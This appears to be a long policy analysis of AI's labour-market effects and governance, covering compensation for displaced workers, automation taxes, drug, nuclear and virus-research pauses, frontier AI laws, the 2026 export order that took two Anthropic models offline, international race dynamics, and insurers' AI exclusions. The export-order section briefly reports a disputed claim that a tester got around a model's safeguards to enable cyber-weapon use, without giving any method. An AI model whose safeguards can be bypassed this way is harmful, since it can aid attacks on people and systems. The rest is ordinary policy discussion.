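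A 2012 evaluation found little or no benefit, and The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, cited it in urging Congress to let the programme expire. The evaluation compared people who took the aid with similar people who didn't, so it couldn't fully allow for hidden differences between them. Many of its subjects also finished training just as the Great Recession began. Hyman's design is better, but its results apply to workers whose cases were close enough for the choice of investigator to matter.

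Wage insurance, which Anthropic also favours for AI, did better for its cost. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, a worker aged 50 or over who took a lower-paid job could receive up to half the difference in pay for up to two years. Hyman, Kovak and Leive's *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers* (2024) compares workers just over 50, who qualified, with almost identical workers just under 50, who did not. It reports that the eligible workers found jobs sooner and earned more in the long run, mainly because they spent less time out of work. The programme paid for itself, presumably because people who return to work sooner pay more tax and draw fewer benefits.

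Wage insurance still replaced little of the loss. Suppose a 50-year-old who earned $40,000 a year finds a job at $30,000 and works until 65. She loses $150,000 over those 15 years, and the insurance pays her $10,000 of it.

A basic income would not depend on finding another job. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt and colleagues, 2024) reports on a trial in Texas and Illinois that gave 1,000 low-income people $1,000 a month for three years, with no conditions. A comparison group of 2,000 people got $50 a month. The recipients were two percentage points less likely to work than the comparison group, worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and didn't find better jobs. Their income apart from the payments was about $1,500 a year lower, so with the payments included they had about $9,900 a year more than the comparison group.

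That amount would have covered most of the loss for someone whose pay fell from $48,000 to $36,000, until the payments stopped. But the recipients were mostly young people on low incomes, not long-serving workers who had lost good jobs. A trial with 1,000 recipients also can't show what would happen to prices, wages or taxes if everybody received the money.

### Which losses anyone could trace to AI

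Trade Adjustment Assistance required an investigator to link each layoff to trade, and a similar programme for AI would have to link layoffs to AI. In some cases this would be easy. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said AI had made many of the jobs unnecessary. The software company Salesforce replaced 4,000 customer-support workers with AI agents. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) cites both cases and reports more than 100,000 technology layoffs in 2025, over half of them blamed on AI.

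A company's explanation for job cuts is weak evidence of their cause. Telling investors that AI has replaced staff sounds better than admitting that the company hired too many people. If companies were taxed for job cuts they blamed on AI, they would soon give other reasons.

Announced layoffs may also be the smaller part of the loss. In August 2025, Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues reported from payroll records that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed workers. Similarly, Autor, Dorn and colleagues found that Chinese imports reduced manufacturing employment in exposed areas mainly because fewer young people started factory jobs, not because older workers left. A 22-year-old who was never hired has no previous wage to replace and no layoff date, and may not know that AI was the reason.

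| Loss | Can officials find the person? | Can they link the loss to AI? |
|---|---|---|
| Mass layoff that the company blames on AI | Yes | Usually, if the company is telling the truth |
| Layoff with another stated reason | Yes | Only by assuming it from her occupation |
| Pay cuts before a layoff, or for those who stay | Yes | Rarely |
| Jobs that companies never offer to young people | No | Only as an average across many people |
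| Lower wages or sales in businesses nearby | Partly | Only as an average across an area |

The Century Foundation, a progressive think tank, has proposed extending Trade Adjustment Assistance to automation. The Labor Department would keep a list of affected occupations and use it alongside information about each layoff. This would be simpler than investigating every employer, but it would pay a translator whose agency closed because its owner retired, and refuse a clerk whose job was automated before the occupation was listed.

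If the state is paying, it has little reason to ask what caused the loss, since a worker who loses 25% of her pay to a merger needs help as much as one who loses it to a chatbot. Paying people according to how much they lost would avoid most disputes over cause, but it would cost more and would still leave out young people who never got a first job. It could also create moral hazard. Hyman warns that firms may lay off more people once they know the workers will qualify for aid.

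### Taxing automation

Officials could tax companies' automation without having to identify who lost out. Pigou's point that customers gain what outdated producers lose seems to count against such a tax, but Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas describe how automation could still have the wrong price. Workers are also customers, so when a firm replaces its staff, other firms lose sales.

Suppose ten identical firms sell to the same customers, and each worker earns $75,000 a year and spends half of it on the industry's products. A worker who is replaced recovers 20% of her income through benefits or other work, so she loses $60,000 a year and the industry loses $30,000 of annual sales. Because the ten firms share sales equally, the firm that replaced her loses only $3,000 of that.

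If replacing a worker with AI saves a firm $10,000 a year, the firm will do it. But every other firm has the same incentive, and when they all act on it, the industry loses $30,000 in sales for every $10,000 it saves. Both owners and workers end up poorer. A promise to hold back wouldn't work, because each firm does better by replacing its workers whatever the others do.

The tax that fixes this is the part of the lost sales that falls on the other firms. If ℓ is the lost sales per replaced worker and N is the number of firms,

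tax = ℓ × (1 − 1/N).

If a layoff reduces sales by $30,000 across ten firms, the tax is $27,000. The firm that lays off the worker also loses $3,000 of its own sales, so it bears the full $30,000. It therefore keeps the worker if AI would save it $10,000 and replaces her if AI would save it $40,000. With a single firm, the tax would be zero because that firm already bears the whole loss. If better retraining or wage insurance restored 60% of a laid-off worker's income instead of 20%, the lost sales would fall to $15,000 and the tax to $13,500.

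A basic income doesn't change the firm's decision in this model. It raises everyone's spending by the same amount whether or not a particular worker keeps her job, so the firm still saves $10,000 and loses $3,000. A tax on profits doesn't change the decision either, because a firm that keeps 75% of a $7,000 gain is still better off.

The result depends heavily on where the money goes. In the basic version, firm owners spend nothing on the industry's products, so its sales fall by whatever workers lose. The problem is smaller if owners spend some of their gains there. Across a whole economy, money that leaves one industry may also be spent in another, and customers gain if AI makes products cheaper. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas say that their measure misses some of that gain. The model gives good reason to worry about layoffs that come faster than people can find new work, but it is weak support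 for taxing every use of AI.

Other economists have defended such a tax as a temporary way to protect workers. Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, who also wrote the model of trial releases for AI, found in *Should Robots Be Taxed?* (2022) that the best robot tax starts above zero and falls to zero. The tax supports the wages of people who trained for routine work before automation. Younger workers can choose other occupations, so once the older ones have retired, the tax only makes the economy less productive.

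On that reasoning, a tax protecting a 45-year-old bookkeeper might last about 20 years. But the reasoning assumes that young people can tell which occupations are safe, which was easier with factory robots. A student who started a computing degree in 2022 could not have known how much code AI would write by the time she graduated. If AI keeps spreading to new kinds of work, there may be no generation that had fair warning, which weakens the argument for ending the tax.

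Both kinds of tax require officials to measure automation, but there is no obvious way to count the workers a firm would have employed without AI. Faivre and Cen warn that even deciding which activities count as AI is difficult. South Korea's measure, often called the first robot tax, avoided this problem by changing an existing tax credit for investment in automation equipment.

### Inequality and the promise to share later

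Even generous payments to displaced workers might not stop AI from increasing inequality. A nurse who keeps her job and her salary can't collect wage insurance, even if the owners of AI companies become far richer. Reducing that gap takes broader taxes and transfers, which don't require recipients to prove a loss.

In the layoff model, a tax on profits is well suited to funding compensation but doesn't slow automation, because it takes a share of the gains without changing how firms produce. Real companies, however, can respond by moving profits abroad or investing less. Autor, Dorn and Hanson use a typical estimate that each dollar of tax costs the economy an extra 40 cents, because taxes discourage some work and investment. Fully replacing the $549 of lost wages per adult in their study would therefore have cost about $770.

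Giving $1,000 a month to each of about 260 million American adults would cost around $3.1 trillion a year, more than half of what the federal government collects, although taxes could recover much of that from richer people. Some American politicians would rather give the public a share of the companies. Faivre and Cen describe a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders that would impose a one-time tax on large AI companies, paid in stock, to start a public investment fund.

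Any of these policies could work if a government kept to it. Economists often judge a change by whether the winners could compensate the losers and still be better off. As Hyman notes, that test doesn't require anyone to pay. Most losses in areas exposed to Chinese imports went uncompensated.

Owners who promise to compensate workers may have reason to break the promise later. Suppose AI would earn owners $100 billion a year and cost workers $40 billion a year, and the owners promise the workers $50 billion a year if they stop opposing it. Both sides would be better off. But once the systems are running and the workers have been replaced, the owners could spend $5 billion on lobbying to end the payments, for a net saving of $45 billion. Workers who foresaw this would refuse the deal, and the country would lose a net gain of $60 billion a year. If they accepted and the payments ended, they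 would lose $40 billion a year.

Trade Adjustment Assistance was a promise that didn't last. Its authorization ran out in July 2022, and the Labor Department stopped accepting new groups of workers. Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026), a report on how to prepare for AI, makes commitment its first principle, ahead of speed.

Governments keep some promises for decades. Most of the extra money that reached areas hit by Chinese imports came through medical, retirement and disability benefits, which cover tens of millions of people and politicians rarely dare to cut. A programme for people who lost their jobs to AI would have fewer defenders, at least until AI had displaced a great many workers. Aid targeted at the people who lost may therefore be the easiest to cancel, while a broad benefit is safer but gives much of its money to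 people who lost nothing.

Paying people early also helps, and Anthropic's capital accounts would do this. A public fund is less secure than accounts that people own, because a later government could spend it. Faivre and Cen point out that Congress can pass tax laws with a simple majority, while most other bills need 60 votes in the Senate. This makes an AI tax easier to create, but also easier for the next majority to repeal.

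A limit on automation could also help ensure that workers receive the promised payments. If firms needed permission to automate each further part of their work, and legislators gave it only while the payments continued, workers would keep some bargaining power after the first layoffs. The limit would have to cover foreign competitors as well, or the work would move to places without one.

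## The record of bans, pauses and approval rules

Restrictions are harder to judge than compensation, because nobody sees the accidents they prevent, and the people who would have gained from the restricted activity usually don't know it. Researchers have tried to count both the harms prevented and the benefits lost in drug approval, so it is the best place to start.

### Drugs that came late

In September 1960 the American company Richardson-Merrell applied to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to sell thalidomide, a sedative that doctors in Europe were already giving to pregnant women for morning sickness. Under the law at the time, a company could start selling a new drug after 60 days unless the FDA objected, and Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, kept objecting.

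Frances Kelsey, the FDA reviewer, thought thalidomide's safety data were poor, and a British report of nerve damage in patients worried her. She didn't suspect that the drug caused birth defects, but she kept sending the application back, which restarted the review period each time. In November 1961 a German doctor linked thalidomide to babies born with short or missing limbs, and the manufacturer withdrew it. The drug harmed more than 10,000 children worldwide. The FDA found 17 cases in the United States, where the company seeking approval had given samples to more than 1,000 doctors for trials.

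Kelsey succeeded without predicting the harm because the law let her withhold approval until the company produced better evidence. That is encouraging for AI, where nobody can list every way a system might fail.

In 1962 Congress went further, requiring companies to prove that a drug worked, as well as that it was safe, and to wait for the FDA's approval before selling it. The economist Sam Peltzman (1973), in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, found that the number of new drugs fell from more than 40 a year to about 16, and concluded that patients had lost more than they gained. His critics replied that the fall had started before 1962 and had also happened in other countries. Thalidomide is a weak argument for the 1962 rules, since Kelsey had already blocked it under the old ones.

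There is better evidence on delay. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge drug companies fees and use the money to hire more reviewers, and reviews became much faster. *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson and colleagues, 2008) estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most 56,000 years to drugs that companies later withdrew as unsafe. On those figures, the earlier delays had lost patients far more years of life than they saved, and the remedy was to pay for more reviewers. That supports the levy on frontier developers described earlier.

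The FDA's standard of proof seems too strict for some diseases and too lax for others. The agency generally accepts a 2.5% chance that a trial will make a useless drug look effective. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, weighed the harm of approving a useless drug with side effects against the harm of rejecting one that works. They found that the best threshold for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly and has few treatments, was around 24–28%, about ten times the usual 2.5%. For prostate cancer it was 1.2–1.5%, which is stricter than the FDA's standard.

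The study's method counts harm to patients, who may also benefit from the drug, and assumes that the agency can withdraw a bad drug. An AI model that could help someone start an epidemic endangers people who never use it, and withdrawing the model wouldn't stop an epidemic that had already begun. So the study is a good reason to be lenient with AI that helps dying patients, but regulators can't use it to decide how strict to be with AI that could help cause epidemics.

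### Reactors

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission licenses every American reactor and keeps its own inspectors at each plant. As far as anyone knows, radiation from a commercial American reactor has never killed a member of the public. Our World in Data, a research site based at Oxford, estimates that coal power kills about 25 people per terawatt-hour of electricity, mostly through air pollution, and that nuclear power kills 0.03, including deaths from Chernobyl and Fukushima.

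The rules also helped make reactors expensive. *Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors* (Lovering, Yip and Nordhaus, 2016) found that American costs per kilowatt nearly tripled for reactors begun between 1967 and 1972. Safety rules multiplied during those years, and builders often had to alter half-finished plants. But South Korea also licenses its reactors, and its costs fell as it built more of them. *Sources of Cost Overrun in Nuclear Power Plant Construction* (Eash-Gates et al., 2020) traced most of the American increase from 1976 to 1987 to indirect costs such as engineering and supervision, which safety rules explain only in part. Licensing probably costs much less when the rules stay the same and companies repeat a design, but neither is likely for frontier AI.

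A safety rule can also cause deaths if it pushes people towards something more dangerous. A one-gigawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time produces about eight terawatt-hours a year. If strict rules led a utility to build a coal plant instead, the pollution would kill about 200 people a year at the rate above, though newer coal plants are cleaner. Germany shut about half of its nuclear capacity after Fukushima. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2019) found that coal plants and imports filled most of the gap, and that the extra air pollution killed roughly 1,100 people a year.

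### Three years without some virus research

The closest thing to an AI pause is the American pause on some virus research. In 2014 one laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of its staff to live anthrax, and another sent out a flu sample that contained a deadly bird flu. That October the White House stopped new federal funding for "gain-of-function" experiments that researchers could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous, or easier to spread through the air between mammals.

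The government enforced the pause through grants. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, halted 21 projects and later made exceptions for ten of them, five on flu and five on MERS. The government only asked laboratories with private or foreign funding to stop voluntarily.

Much depended on which experiments the rules covered. In 2016 the NIH let the non-profit EcoHealth Alliance go on funding experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology that put parts of newly found bat coronaviruses into a second bat virus. The NIH reasoned that nobody had shown that the second virus infected people. It told EcoHealth to stop and report if any of the hybrids grew more than ten times as well as that virus. In 2021 the NIH said that mice infected with one hybrid had become sicker than expected and that EcoHealth had failed to report this promptly, which EcoHealth disputed. The NIH had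 relied on the researchers to report when they passed its limit, although the viruses in those experiments were too different from the one that causes COVID-19 to have started the pandemic.

The pause ended in December 2017, when the government replaced it with a panel to review any project likely to create an enhanced pandemic pathogen. By 2021 the panel had looked at three projects. In May 2025 President Trump ordered another pause, covering more kinds of microbe, until officials wrote a stricter policy.

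Nobody knows whether the first pause prevented an outbreak. It delayed about half of the 21 projects by up to three years, and it gave officials time to commission a risk assessment and design the review. It also shows that a government can stop a narrow kind of research when it funds nearly all of it. The U.S. government cannot use funding in this way to stop companies that build AI with their own money.

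### What the AI laws require

Most of the rules that now apply to frontier developers require them to provide information. The table lists the main ones. An "operation" is a single calculation during training, and lawmakers use the total number of operations as a rough measure of how powerful a model is.

| Law | Whom it covers | What it requires | Can officials block a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
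| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with most duties on those with over $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, publish a report with each new model, report critical incidents within 15 days, protect whistleblowers | No |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents within 72 hours | No |
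| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar disclosure and reporting, plus a yearly independent audit | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Models that the law presumes risky above 10²⁵ operations | Test and evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, secure it, report serious incidents | Yes, the European Commission can restrict or withdraw it |

The Illinois law goes furthest among the American laws because it requires yearly third-party audits of a company's safety practices (Edinger, 2026, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*). But an auditor who finds poor practices can only report them.

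The closest California's law comes to a limit is requiring large developers to follow their own frameworks. If a company promises not to release a model above some level of danger and then releases it, the state can fine it up to $1 million. But the company writes the promise itself and may change it as long as it publishes the change. The fine is also small compared with the value of a $5 billion release.

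Legislators have tried to go further. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or similar harm, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that removed it.

Europe's rules are stronger on paper, but the Commission's powers to enforce them against frontier models began only on 2 August 2026, so there is almost no record yet. China has required approval for longer. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that every AI service open to the Chinese public must pass a security assessment and register before launch, and that more than 700 large models had done so by the end of 2025. The paper presents this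 as proof that approval in advance can coexist with a fast-moving industry. This is decent evidence, but China's reviewers concentrate on content, and checking whether a chatbot repeats forbidden opinions is much easier than checking whether it could help make a pathogen.

### The order that took two models offline

The United States used an export law to block a frontier model in 2026. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours (Rozenshtein 2026, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*).

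The two sides disagreed about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both sides had found a way around Fable's safeguards that made it possible to operate a cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a few minor software vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and other public models could also find. There was no published standard that might have settled the dispute. Rozenshtein thinks the legal authority was plausible, but that Congress needs to set standards and a process if Washington means to switch models on and off.

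The order worked very quickly, which liability can't do, and ended quickly too. Commerce lifted it on 30 June after Anthropic agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*. The US government had meanwhile asked OpenAI to release its GPT-5.6 model only to vetted partners, as Sobhan (2026) reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

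Amodei had called for a power to block dangerous releases only days before the letter arrived, but he wanted outside testing and protection against political favouritism. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth, whose department was already in a dispute with Anthropic, publicly celebrated the order. When a regulator acts on evidence it doesn't publish, people will always suspect it of punishing an enemy, and sometimes they will be right.

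### The call to prohibit superintelligence

Some people want to go much further than testing each release. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which called for a ban on developing AI that would outperform people at essentially all mental work. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that such AI could be built safely and the public strongly supported building it. More than 100,000 people signed the statement, including Geoffrey Hinton, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the conservative strategist Steve Bannon.

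One objection is that the first condition might never hold. Scientists may not agree that a system is controllable until they have studied something very similar, which the ban would stop anyone from building. Supporters can answer that the law should put the burden of proof on the developer, as it did with thalidomide. But Richardson-Merrell could have run better animal trials, and there is no clear equivalent for a system smarter than the people testing it. Nobody knows whether studying weaker systems would be enough.

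In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build it first, the benefits are great and he believes safe AI is possible. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

For anyone who worries about restriction in general, the most serious concern is the benefits it would delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei writes that his father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later. About 60 million people die each year. If superintelligence would eventually prevent one death in ten, each year of delay would mean six million more deaths, or about 0.075% of the eight billion people alive. On those assumptions, a year's delay is worth it if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage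 points, or about one in 1,300, even without counting future generations.

That threshold is easily met for anyone who thinks the danger is several per cent and that an extra year would help much, but impossibly high for someone like LeCun, who thinks the danger is negligible. The calculation also overstates the harm of waiting if weaker AI can find many of the cures, since the statement would not restrict weaker AI. It can't show whether people would use the year well, and the virus pause isn't reassuring, since it ended in a panel with almost nothing to do.

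### Six weeks at Anthropic

Amodei's November essay also announced that Anthropic itself would delay pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. He said that no incident had prompted the delay and that the company wanted better security for its model weights and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its makers intend. Anthropic also moved more than 100 technical staff from improving its models to safety work, as Rojas (2026) reported in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*.

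Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, estimated that the six weeks postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. In the project's response, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026), Eli Lifland says the model behind the estimate probably understates the delay slightly.

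The gap between 42 days and three is less strange than it looks. Anthropic's research didn't stop, so in January the company can start training with better methods than it had in November, and make up most of the time. A pause on one step of a process mostly rearranges the work around it. (The drug trials in the earlier example had no such escape, because a company can't sell the pills while it waits.)

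Anthropic also promised, as an experiment, not to use each new frontier model for capabilities research in the first 14 days after training it. Amodei wants a law that sets the wait at 60 to 90 days. The purpose is to slow the loop in which AI builds better AI. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested similar waits with the AI Futures Project's model in their paper on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*.

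| Measure | Full automation of AI research | Nearly all white-collar work | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait for every new model | 2 weeks later | 4 weeks later | 37 days later |
| 60-day wait | About 2 months (60–90 days) | 3.5–5 months (60–90 days) | 126 days later |

The waits have a larger effect than the training delay because they apply to every model and add up. The effect is still smaller than one might expect, because researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. All of these numbers come from one forecasting model, so the two analyses don't independently confirm each other, and the model's uncertainty is very wide.

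The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 km/h to 50. After the November essay, he changed the second figure to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026). The new comparison is fair if time is what matters. But Anthropic gave security and alignment as its reasons, and six weeks may be plenty to fix a weakness that would let a spy copy the weights, though nobody outside the company can tell whether it was.

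### Judges who know less than the players

A common weakness in approval rules is that the company usually knows more than the official, as the Fable dispute shows. Lifland thinks contested judgement calls are unavoidable because the science of assessing AI risk is so immature. He would still give the government the power to block models, because he thinks trusting companies to weigh public risks against their own profits is worse. Amodei proposes placing independent evaluators inside each company with roughly an employee's access, and Anthropic has begun to do this. That would close much of the gap in knowledge, though evaluators who work beside a company's staff for years may come to share its views.

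A second safeguard is to keep liability alongside the rules. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Amodei as still supporting this.

Rules based on a fixed computing threshold go out of date as algorithms improve. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho et al., Epoch AI, 2024) estimated that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continues, matching a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today will take an eighth as many, 1.25 × 10²⁵, in two years. That is well below California's threshold, and a few months later the figure will fall below Europe's too. Officials can change the threshold, and the European Commission may do so without new legislation. But if they keep lowering it, it will cover more and more companies, many of them harmless, while the most dangerous new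 systems pull further ahead.

### Rules that suit the companies

Regulatory capture, in which regulators end up serving the industry they oversee, can make rules too weak. One expert in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 specialists, warned that competition drives AI companies to lobby for deregulation or to set the standards themselves. When Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July, he said many in Washington were "captive to special interests" (Dougherty, 2026, *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks*).

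Capture can also make rules too heavy for everyone else. If every developer had to buy a $5 million audit, it would take 0.01% of revenue from a company earning $50 billion and 10% from one earning $50 million. Faivre and Cen fear a similar result from an AI tax, which could pass in a weakened form that protects the biggest firms and shifts the cost to smaller ones. The state laws avoid most of this problem by exempting companies with less than $500 million in revenue. The more plausible worry is that capture has made those laws too weak, since they mostly hold developers to standards the developers wrote.

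Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking American antitrust law, which forbids competitors to agree to restrict what they produce. Good intentions are a poor defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v United States* (1978), engineers argued that their ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. An agreement among AI developers to delay their next models for safety looks similar. A company that delays alone, or because a statute requires it, faces much less legal risk, which is a reason to require such delays by law.

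### Moving elsewhere

Restricted activity also moves to suppliers the restriction doesn't cover. The day after Commerce ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, a model anyone could download, and advertised it as free of borders. Japan's Sakana offered a system without "the risk of export controls". Graylin and Rosenwasser present both offers as responses to the order. They also report that Chinese open-weight models went from under 2% of usage on OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many models, in late 2024 to about 61% among the top models in 2026.

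This evidence is weaker than it sounds. Z.ai must have trained its model long before the order, so the order can explain the advertising but not the model. Nearly all of the growth on OpenRouter also came earlier, when Chinese models were cheap and good and nobody was restricting American ones. The episode does show that customers could switch to another model immediately. Some of them will have switched to one with weaker safeguards than the one the government took away, much as German utilities burned more coal.

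Looser rules elsewhere weaken some restrictions more than others. If a state requires an audit of every company that sells there, companies have little reason to leave, because they would lose their customers in that state. A tax on domestic data centres is easier to avoid, and Faivre and Cen expect some companies to look for places with more favourable rules. A limit on building superintelligence is the hardest case, because one country that ignores it could undo the whole effort.

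### When rival countries would stop

Suppose two countries are deciding whether to race for superintelligence. Winning is worth $10 trillion to a country, and losing costs it $4 trillion. If both race, each has an even chance of winning, so each expects to gain $3 trillion before counting accidents. If only one races, there is a 10% chance of a disaster that hurts both countries equally. If both race, they cut corners and the chance rises to 20%. If neither races, nothing changes. Each country's choice then depends on how bad it thinks the disaster would be.

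| Damage to each country | What happens |
|---|---|
| Under $15 trillion | Both race, and both expect to gain |
| $15–70 trillion | Both race, though both would be better off if neither did |
| $70–100 trillion | Each would stop if the other raced, and race if the other stopped |
| Over $100 trillion | Each stops, whatever the other does |

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. Along these lines, a country that thinks the race could end in extinction should stop even if no other country does, because losing the race would be better. But a country that expects a very bad recession at worst will race. This makes a moratorium difficult when leaders disagree about the danger, since those who are confident that it is limited will keep racing.

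*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) describes a similar problem among companies, using a model of firms competing to build AI that matches general human ability. Once the market passes a certain size, the firms race even though they expect success to leave them worse off. In the model, mergers, resource limits and ways for firms to commit themselves to caution can help only under some conditions.

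In the second row of the table, both countries would sign an agreement to stop and both would be tempted to cheat, so it matters whether each can check on the other. Arms treaties have varied in whether they allow such checks. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, American inspectors watched the gates of a Soviet missile factory for years. The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran an enormous secret biological weapons programme while it was a member.

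AI is probably somewhere in between. Training a frontier model takes a huge data centre that satellites can see, and only a few companies make the chips. But a data centre that trains a forbidden model looks much like one that answers customers' questions, so inspectors would need to know what the chips are doing, and companies and armies would be very reluctant to tell them. Work on better algorithms is even harder to police, since a few researchers can do it with modest computers.

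In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies asked the American government to support building tools to deliberately slow automated AI research, because no company or country wants to slow down alone. Their statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), doesn't call for a pause. The AI Futures Project wants to use such tools soon, and Axios' *First look* (2026) reported the group's proposal to delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland would have the United States pause AI research now to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China refused, the United States would resume as slowly as it could without falling behind.

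Amodei also favours coordinating with China, while keeping the controls that stop it from buying the best chips. He and Lifland differ most on how much time safety needs. Amodei's essay relies mainly on slowing down at home, and he estimates that American companies are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown. If Lifland is right, the United States would use up its entire lead and still need years more, which no domestic law could provide.

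## How insurers have treated AI risk

Insurers' choices are rough evidence of which AI harms money can cover. Governments can put off deciding which AI risks to restrict, but an insurer has to decide what it will pay for every time a policy comes up for renewal, and it loses its own money if it charges too little. The evidence is rough because an insurer that refuses a risk may think it is too dangerous or may just not know how to price it.

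### What ordinary policies leave out

Insurers wrote most current business policies before generative AI became common, so the policies often cover AI losses without mentioning them. The industry calls this silent cover, and many insurers moved to end it in 2025 and 2026.

The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, created optional forms that let insurers exclude generative AI from general liability policies. These policies cover businesses that are sued over injuries or property damage. *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, published by the Big I, a trade association of insurance agents, gives January 2026 as the starting date. It distinguishes generative AI, which creates new text, images, audio, video or code, from AI that only processes data and makes decisions. Carrier Management (2026) reported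 that one of the forms removes cover for bodily injury, property damage and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes libel.

Some insurers have gone further. W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, an accountant sued over bad tax advice could lose her coverage just because the client's lawyer wrongly alleged that she got the advice from a chatbot. *The AI Coverage Gap*, by insurance-dispute lawyers at Lathrop GPM, describes "absolute" exclusions that apply whenever a company uses or develops AI.

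The fullest account of the market is Gregory Allen's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (CSIS, 2026). It lists Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG, Tokio Marine, W.R. Berkley, Great American and Fairfax among the insurers seeking AI exclusions. More than 60 insurance groups filed for them in 2026, and state regulators approved over 80% of the requests. Florida, Connecticut and Maryland approved the most, according to PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In*. In July, ISO confirmed that it was drafting further exclusions for AI agents.

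These figures count permissions to exclude AI, which insurers may not use. AIG, for example, said it had no current plans to do so. Allen thinks exclusions could become normal at the next round of renewals, but that hasn't happened yet.

Several kinds of policy still pay for some AI losses. *AEye on Coverage* (2026), by the law firm Jones Day, suggests that directors' insurance may cover a company that investors sue for exaggerating what its AI can do. Cyber or property insurance may cover a delivery firm whose AI system fails and stops its lorries.

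The Geneva Association, an insurance industry think tank, compared 14 types of AI risk with eight kinds of business policy and marked 90 of the 112 combinations as excluded. The count overstates the gap in coverage, because a company needs only one policy to cover each risk. If a job applicant sues a business over a biased hiring tool, the business can claim on its employment policy even though its cyber policy excludes the claim.

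### What insurers have started to sell

A few insurers now sell cover written for AI.

| Seller | What it covers | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Munich Re, since 2018 | An AI tool that performs below an agreed accuracy | Customer and insurer agree the target in advance |
| AXA XL, since 2024 | Tampering with training data, infringement of usage rights, breaches of the EU AI Act | Only companies that develop or deploy their own generative models |
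| Armilla AI | Poor performance, invented answers, breaches of regulations | Up to $25 million per customer |
| Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) | AI agents | Up to $50 million per customer, with outside tests every quarter |

These insurers can usually check what they are covering. Munich Re evaluated the mortgage-screening tool it insures, and AIUC requires its customers to meet a safety standard that testers can audit. AXA XL's policy excludes businesses that only use a service such as ChatGPT, which is how most small businesses use AI.

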